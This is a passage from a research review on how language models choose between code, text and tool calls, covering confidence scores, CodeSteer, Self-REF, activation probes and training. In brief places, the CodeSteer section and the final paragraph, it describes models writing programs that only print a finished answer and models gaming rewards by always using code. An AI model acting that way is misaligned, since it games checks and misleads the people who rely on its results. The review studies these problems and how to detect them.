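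One question was whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*. A Qwen3 model had reasoned that Gandhi died in 1948 and the show began in 1959, so the answer should be false. After the sentence expressing doubt, it called the search tool to look up both dates.

Saxena and Upadhyay measure two properties. Sensitivity is how far the sentence moves the choice:

Sensitivity = share of questions delegated to the tool after doubt − share delegated after confidence

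Sensitivity was positive in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 20.6 percentage points. Two larger models accessed through hosting companies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, moved by 53 to 70 points.

Targeting measures whether the model changes its choice on the right questions. The researchers compared each choice with the one the model had made before they added a sentence. A change is well targeted if the model switches to calling the tool on a question it failed alone, or to answering directly on a question it solved alone. As a chance baseline, they calculated the share of changes that would be well targeted if the same number had fallen on random questions with the same original choice.

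| Model and questions | Sensitivity | Changes well targeted | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 14.0 points | 58.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemma4-31B, StrategyQA | 17.3 points | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B, MuSiQue | 24.2 points | 36.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 66.5 points | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, StrategyQA | 70.0 points | 47.7% | 48.9% |

A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, and the median advantage over random selection was 2 points. The share is below half mainly because 72% of the changes were from answering directly to calling the tool, and the models could already solve most of the questions without it.

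The low targeting is easy to misread because the experimenters added both sentences to every question, so the sentences contained no information about which questions the model would fail. Targeting could only come from the model following a sentence on some questions and not on others. A model that always followed it would change every choice it could and score exactly at the random baseline, so very high sensitivity nearly rules out good targeting in this design.

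The results show that the models seldom act against a wrong signal, but they don't show that an accurate signal would fail. If the sentence of doubt had appeared only on questions the model was about to get wrong, following it just as often would have sent the right questions to the tool.

Even with no added sentence, the models' choices slightly reflected their competence. In 17 of the 18 combinations, they called the tool more often on questions they failed alone than on questions they solved alone, by a median of 5.6 points. The corresponding gap in Cheng and colleagues' data ranges from −6 to 31 points.

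The prospect of a poor search also doesn't fully explain why the models skipped the tool. When the researchers replaced the search tool with a free expert that the prompt said would return a correct worked answer, the nine open models still answered 19% to 96% of questions themselves. In the run without a tool, they had failed 11% to 45% of those questions.

The experiment never ran the tool calls, so it measured choices and not final accuracy. Sensitivity may also include effects of wording that have little to do with confidence. The neutral sentence "This is the answer I arrived at" lowered Qwen3-32B's tool use on StrategyQA by 31 points, more than the sentence expressing confidence did.

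### Telling the model to obey its scores

The 2024 self-estimate prompt asks for two scores and then relies on the model to act on them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested a similar instruction on ten models (this is a third Wang, with a different team). A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. A model with confidence c should answer only if c − λ(1 − c) is at least zero, which means

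c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

When the penalty is 10 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. It should usually have abstained, but its choices matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

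The team applied the threshold to the stated confidence after the fact. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled to allow for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for abstaining every time. Enforcing the rule made the models' choices follow their stated confidence, but that confidence was still far too high.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, report better compliance when the prompt states the confidence threshold. They told GPT-4o to answer a multiple-choice question only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to pass it on. GPT-4o passed on more questions as T rose, and its confidence, measured beforehand from its word probabilities, predicted which questions it would pass on.

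But it followed the rule loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to pass as to answer at a T of only about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3's behavior. The team then tried 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them, Gemma passed on more than 80% of the questions when T was 100%.

Kumaran's team also shifted Gemma's activations along a direction, which moved its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is weaker evidence that confidence causes the choice than it seems. The team built the direction from cases that differed in the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, so we would expect a shift along it to change abstention.

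Writing a rule into the prompt is also less reliable than having software apply it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching. After five such judgments in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped searching and answered on its own for only one of 284 questions. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right. Prompt instructions to answer after five useless results in a row produced partial compliance at best.

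Choices like these can even depend on irrelevant text. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) reports that a short earlier exchange about penguins cut one model's optional checks from 14 of 48 sessions to none.

The studies by Cheng's team and by Saxena and Upadhyay suggest that scores written into a reply will often affect the choice that follows, whether or not they are right. In Barkan and colleagues' contract test, decisions also mostly followed inflated estimates. Asking for scores could therefore make self-routing worse if a wrong score replaces a choice that would have been at least slightly informed without it. Neither Cheng's team nor Saxena and Upadhyay compared two scores for the same question or offered a choice between code and text, so the size of this effect for the 2024 prompt is unknown.

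A safer design collects the scores in a separate call and has a program pick the mode with the higher one. This guarantees that the choice follows the scores and avoids the prompt's vague rule about close scores. In the 14-task test, it would have helped wherever a model rated code higher but answered in text.

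## Other ways to choose the mode: trained choosers, internal signals and trying both

A confidence score stated before an attempt contains no information about how the attempt turned out. A system can get that information by running both modes on the task, or by learning from past tasks which mode tends to succeed. It can also read the model's internal activations, which may contain more information about the task than its stated score. Unlike asking for a score, these methods require extra computation, labelled examples or access to the model's weights.

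### Choosing between two finished answers

*Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had a model solve each problem once by chain of thought and once by writing a program, as in PAL. If the two answers agreed, the system returned that answer. If they differed, the system gave the model the question and both solutions, and the model picked one and briefly explained its choice. The prompt for this step included worked examples in which the team had put an error into one solution. For the three main models, it included the program's code but not its output.

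The team also measured concordance after the fact, meaning how often the model picked the right solution when exactly one was right. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the concordance of a chooser that always picks the mode with the higher overall accuracy.

| Model | Text | Code | Model picks | Hindsight oracle | Concordance | Always the better mode |
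|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 75% | 63% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 80.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% | 89.4% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 73% | 55% |

All three models beat the better fixed mode, by between a fifth and two fifths of the oracle's gain. Picking a finished solution beat both fixed modes in 19 of the 24 combinations of three models and eight problem sets, tied with the better mode in three and did worse than it in two. About half of the gains were below one percentage point.

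The results depend on the order of the two solutions in the prompt. On problems where exactly one solution was right, Codex picked the text solution 72% of the time when it came first and 17% when it came second. With text first, Codex scored 69.9%, less than it would have scored by always using code. The table shows each model's accuracy with whichever order worked better on GSM8K. Averaged over both orders, the gain over always using the better single mode is about 0.8 points for Codex, 1.3 for ChatGPT and 0.8 for GPT-4.

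A model also doesn't need to know its own abilities to judge finished solutions. In another test, ChatGPT wrote the text solutions and Codex wrote the programs. Accuracy was 81.2% when ChatGPT chose between them and 84.4% when GPT-4 did, even though GPT-4 had written neither. But GPT-4 could solve 94.6% of these problems alone, so there would be little reason to use it only as a judge.

A chooser that sees both answers can in principle benefit from lucky attempts, which can't be predicted in advance. Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to choose between two text solutions, one written with slightly more randomness. A perfect chooser would have gained 7.5 points, almost as much as the 8.6 points available from choosing between text and code. ChatGPT picked the right solution only 52% of the time and gained nothing. Its errors may be easier to spot when one solution is in code and the other in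 text.

The team also derived a formula for the gain that works with chances of success instead of single outcomes. Let d be the size of the difference between the two modes' chances on a task, and r the probability of picking the better one. Compared with always using the mode that is better overall, the gain is the average over all tasks of:

- d × r, if the other mode is better on that task
- −d × (1 − r), if the usual mode is better on that task

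A chooser can therefore pick the worse mode on most tasks and still raise accuracy, if its mistakes are on tasks where the two modes perform almost equally well. Suppose text is one point better on 90% of tasks and 60 points better on another 5%, while code is 50 points better on the last 5%. A chooser that wrongly picks code for the first group but chooses correctly for the other two is right on only 10% of tasks. Its accuracy is still 1.6 points higher than always using text (0.05 × 50 − 0.90 × 1).

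Trying both modes requires at least two attempts per problem, but a system that already makes many attempts can benefit from mixing them. With ChatGPT, five rounds of text, code and selection, followed by a majority vote, scored 88.2% and cost $29 for 1,319 problems. A vote over 15 text solutions scored 87.4% and cost $34, and a vote over 80 text solutions scored 88.2% and cost $180.

### Letting the model write a new answer

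The 14-task study included a looser version of this idea, called Code + Text + Sum. The model answers once in text and once in code, and software runs the program. In a third call, the model receives the question, both answers and the program's output. It is told to choose the best answer, or to propose a new one if both seem wrong, and it may write another program.

Chen and colleagues report that this method had the highest average normalised score of the ten they tested, at 79.5. Always using code scored 77.2, and self-estimated confidence scored 69.4. The method beat both fixed modes for four of the six models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gained almost eight points over always using code, but GPT-3.5 lost about four and o1-preview three.

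A model may see the right answer and still not use it. GPT-3.5 solved every multiplication problem in code and 15% in text, but after seeing both answers it gave the right one for only 26% of the problems. On letter counting, where its code was also always right, it scored 67%. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 can't reliably tell the better answer from the worse one.

Some of GPT-4o's improvement came from new answers. On the game of 24, it scored 33% with this method, although choosing perfectly between its fixed-mode answers would have given at most 28%.

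Code + Text + Sum used about 3,680 tokens per question, over five times as many as always using code (683), and took 17.4 seconds instead of 10.3. Returning the program's output to the model and letting it revise its answer once raised the average for always using code to 78.6. This used only about 1,275 tokens but took 23 seconds. The 78.6 average may cover only the three GPT models for which the paper plots revisions, but Code + Text + Sum scored about the same on those three (79.0). Much of its benefit may therefore come from having the model review the program's output, which doesn't require a text answer.

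Trying both did worse in the follow-up study, *CodeSteer*, where Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 37 tasks. The combined method, Code + Text + Sum, scored 63.1, while always writing code after a step-by-step analysis scored 69.6. On Sudoku, code solved every puzzle and text solved none, but the combined method solved 12%. The combined method beat the same code prompt on the original 14 tasks, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the reversal. The larger set has more tasks on which text almost always fails, so the text answer may have misled GPT-4o more often than it helped.

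### A chooser trained on results

In the follow-up study, the team also fine-tuned a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a question and decide whether GPT-4o should answer it in code or text. The training questions came from 28 of the 37 tasks and differed from the test questions. The other nine tasks were new to the chooser.

A trained chooser can learn from GPT-4o's actual successes and failures. For example, it could learn that GPT-4o's programs work for Sudoku but not for BoxNet, even if GPT-4o's own confidence doesn't reflect this.

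The table gives normalised scores and the average number of tokens GPT-4o used. The token counts leave out the small model.

| Method | All 37 tasks | 28 training tasks | 9 new tasks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always text, step by step | 52.1 | 56.7 | 37.9 | 1,111 |
| Always code, after analysis | 69.6 | 71.6 | 63.2 | 950 |
| OpenAI's Code Interpreter | 70.5 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 1,176 |
| GPT-4o guiding itself, with hints | 74.8 | 77.0 | 67.9 | 1,193 |
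| Trained one-step chooser | 77.9 | 79.7 | 72.1 | 587 |
| CodeSteer, several rounds | 86.4 | 88.1 | 81.3 | 4,693 |

Compared with always using code, Code Interpreter scored about the same and the trained chooser scored eight points higher. The trained chooser's advantage was just as large on the new tasks, though some of them resemble tasks it trained on. One asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a given target, much like the game of 24.

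Part of the chooser's gain came from better answers than the fixed text and code modes gave. On five of the 37 tasks, it scored higher than the text and code scores added together, which would be impossible if it only chose between their answers. On the eight queens puzzle, for instance, it scored 52%, while code scored 35% and text scored zero. Chen and colleagues describe the method as single-step guidance, so GPT-4o probably received different instructions than in the fixed modes.

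Without those five tasks, the chooser's plain average is 72.4%, about the same as the 72.5% from using whichever fixed mode scored higher on each task. Always using code averages 67.8%. In the 14-task test, choosing by GPT-4o's own estimates gained only about two of the seven points that using the better mode for each task would have gained. The comparison is loose because the tasks and prompts differ, and some of the chooser's remaining gain may come from better answers rather than better choices of mode.

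In this study, the version closest to the self-estimate prompt had GPT-4o guide itself over several rounds, with hints about the tasks and two automatic checks on its work. It scored about three points lower than the small trained chooser, which made a single decision.

The chooser used fewer of GPT-4o's tokens than always using code, but took 20.1 seconds per question instead of 8.9. Training it also requires tasks with checkable answers, and what it learns about GPT-4o's programs could be wrong for a newer model.

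### Guidance over several rounds

In the full CodeSteer system, a small model of the same kind guides GPT-4o. It first prompts GPT-4o to use either code or text. After each answer, it either accepts the answer or gives new instructions, for example to write a more thorough program or to switch to text after several failed programs. It stops after at most five rounds.

Two checks give the guide information that a confidence score lacks. The self-answer checker has GPT-4o write a program that tests whether its current answer meets the conditions of the question. The symbolic checker is a fixed script that scans the code for signs of real computation, such as loops and searches through combinations, and flags the code as possibly too simple if it finds too few. This is meant to catch programs that only print a finished answer, as some did for the game of 24.

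In the first of two training stages, GPT-4o played both guide and solver, and the team kept about 12,000 conversations that ended in a correct answer. A conversation with a failed text answer followed by a correct code answer also counted, so training on all rounds equally could have taught the guide to start with text. To reduce this problem, the team doubled the weight of the last two rounds.

In the second stage, the guide learned from about 5,500 pairs of instructions, one better than the other. The team let each conversation branch into two or three alternatives at every step and scored each step as follows:

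- A final step in round i scores 15 − i if the answer is correct and −i if it is wrong.
- An earlier step scores the average of the steps that follow it.

A correct answer in round 2 scores 13 and one in round 5 scores 10, so the guide learns to finish quickly. If an instruction leads to two continuations that both end in round 3, one correct (12) and one wrong (−3), it scores their average, 4.5. The team only used pairs whose scores differed by more than 2 and included at least one positive score. Without the second condition, the guide could have learned to prefer a wrong answer in round 2 (−2) to one in round 5 (−5), and so to give up early.

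CodeSteer scored 86.4, but it used eight times as many GPT-4o tokens as the one-step chooser and took 63.8 seconds per question on a single graphics processor. Its score fell to 79.1 without the second stage of training, to 77.3 without the symbolic checker and to 75.0 without the self-answer checker. The last two scores are below the one-step chooser's 77.9, so CodeSteer's advantage seems to depend heavily on checking the work. There is little sign that its first choice between code and text is better.

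The guide also worked with models it had not trained on. On five tasks, it raised the normalised scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 29.1 to 92.0, Mistral Large from 31.0 to 59.8 and GPT-3.5 from 8.6 to 42.3. This suggests that much of what it learned applies to language models in general. But the baseline scores came from giving the models only the question. None of the three could solve Sudoku that way, and an ordinary search program can, so always using code might have produced much of the same gain.

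### Training a model to mark its own doubts

A model can also learn to produce a better confidence score. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method for this called Self-REF, which adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for confidence and one for doubt.

The model first answers training questions with known answers. The team then adds the confidence token after each correct answer and the doubt token after each wrong one, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The model learns to produce the appropriate token after its answer. It also learns from the content of its correct answers, but the method blocks it from learning the content of the wrong ones, because learning from them would make those errors more likely.

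In use, the model answers a question and the system reads the probabilities it assigns to the two tokens:

Confidence = P(confidence token) / (P(confidence token) + P(doubt token))

With Self-REF, the system passes a question to a stronger model if the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. Chuang and colleagues used Self-REF to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with Llama 3 70B as the stronger model, on questions about general knowledge, science, medicine and school mathematics. They varied the threshold so that the small model passed on from none to all of the questions. Self-REF consistently beat three other measures of confidence: the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to "yes" when asked if it was confident, and the probabilities of the words in its answer.

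Fine-tuning can improve the answers as well as the scores, so comparing with a model that wasn't fine-tuned could exaggerate the value of the new tokens. The team partly controlled for this by also testing word probabilities from a fine-tuned model.

The method would need changes to choose between code and text, because its score covers only the mode the model has just used. Switching a doubtful question from text to code is also not usually safe, unlike passing it to a model nine times larger. Chuang and colleagues didn't test a version for choosing modes, but one could train on the question alone, with one pair of tokens for success in code and another for success in text. The system would then compare two scores based on actual results.

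### Reading the choice from the model's activations

The hidden-state probes that predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 can also control a model's choices. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a method for this, Probe&Prefill. Before the model writes anything, a probe estimates whether the model needs a tool from its activations at the end of the question. The system then writes the first sentence of the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. The probe adds less than a millisecond.

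To train the probe, the team had each model attempt 900 tasks without tools and labelled a tool as necessary for each task the model failed. The tasks included arithmetic, factual questions and predicting what a short program prints. The table shows results on 2,250 test tasks, first with the model's usual behaviour and then with the probe at its middle threshold.

| Model | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, with probe | Change in tool calls |
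|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, but the change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost ten points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained five. The gain probably didn't come from the probe's choices, because which opening sentence Llama-3.3-70B received had little effect on it, and its accuracy therefore stayed between 88% and 89% at every threshold. Having any opening sentence seems to have helped it.

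The study also includes a rare direct comparison between a probe and stated confidence. On Qwen3-4B, the team used four signals to pick the opening sentence and kept everything else the same. The signals were the probe, the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100 that it could answer without tools, its probability of saying "no" when asked whether it could, and its probability of starting a tool call. Each cell shows accuracy and the average number of tool calls per task. Stricter cut-offs skip more calls.

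| Signal | Loose cut-off | Middle cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 89.5%, 1.03 calls | 89.5%, 1.03 calls | 82.4%, 0.52 calls |
| Yes-or-no question | 88.6%, 0.95 calls | 85.5%, 0.62 calls | 81.4%, 0.50 calls |
| Probability of a tool call | 86.7%, 0.94 calls | 82.9%, 0.60 calls | 78.4%, 0.45 calls |
| Hidden-state probe | 91.1%, 0.99 calls | 88.5%, 0.58 calls | 84.8%, 0.46 calls |

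The probe made fewer calls than stated confidence and was more accurate, but only by two or three points. So many tasks had the same stated confidence that the loose and middle cut-offs produced identical results, and no cut-off in the test gave between 0.52 and 1.03 calls per task. A system limited to an average of 0.75 calls per task could use the probe but would have trouble using the stated scores.

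Much of the probe's success may come from signs of difficulty in the question. As a control, the team trained a second probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without telling it which tasks Qwen3-4B had failed. At the strict cut-off, this probe scored 82.2% with 0.47 calls per task, less than three points below the original. The original also had more training examples, including tasks of medium difficulty, so the gap may overstate how much it gained from information specific to Qwen3-4B. The paper acknowledges that the probe may rely on surface cues.

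Results on existing search benchmarks were less convincing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. With only 250 questions, that rise could be due to chance. Surprisingly, a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches even further, to 367, and left accuracy at 26.0%, so a probe wasn't necessary to reduce searches.

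Like the need estimators trained by Wu's team, this probe predicts whether the model will fail without a tool, not whether the tool would help. To choose between code and text, it would have to be trained on the results of both modes. The probe seems to need little data, since even 90 labelled tasks gave an AUROC above 0.81 for every model. But it does need the model's activations, which companies usually don't offer for commercial models.

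### Training the choice into the model

Training can also build the choice into the model that solves the task. In the same tool study, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples, improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy but didn't teach it to skip unnecessary tool calls. The examples were direct answers for tasks the model could solve alone and tool calls for tasks it couldn't. With 900 examples, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but the number of tool calls hardly changed. With 6,000 examples, accuracy was 90.0% and the model made slightly more calls than before training.

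Reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of imitation, can produce larger gains. R1-Code-Interpreter, a 2025 project that combined it with supervised training, raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning and planning tasks from 44.1% to 72.4%. It is unclear from accuracy alone whether the increase came from better programs, from learning which kinds of task suit code, or from learning the model's own limits.

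A model rewarded only for correct final answers can score well by using code almost every time, if running code rarely does harm. Yang's team avoided this by rewarding correct decisions about when to hand over a question. But a model could still earn that reward by learning which questions are hard for models of its size. Testing its choices on a second model with different strengths would show whether it had done this.
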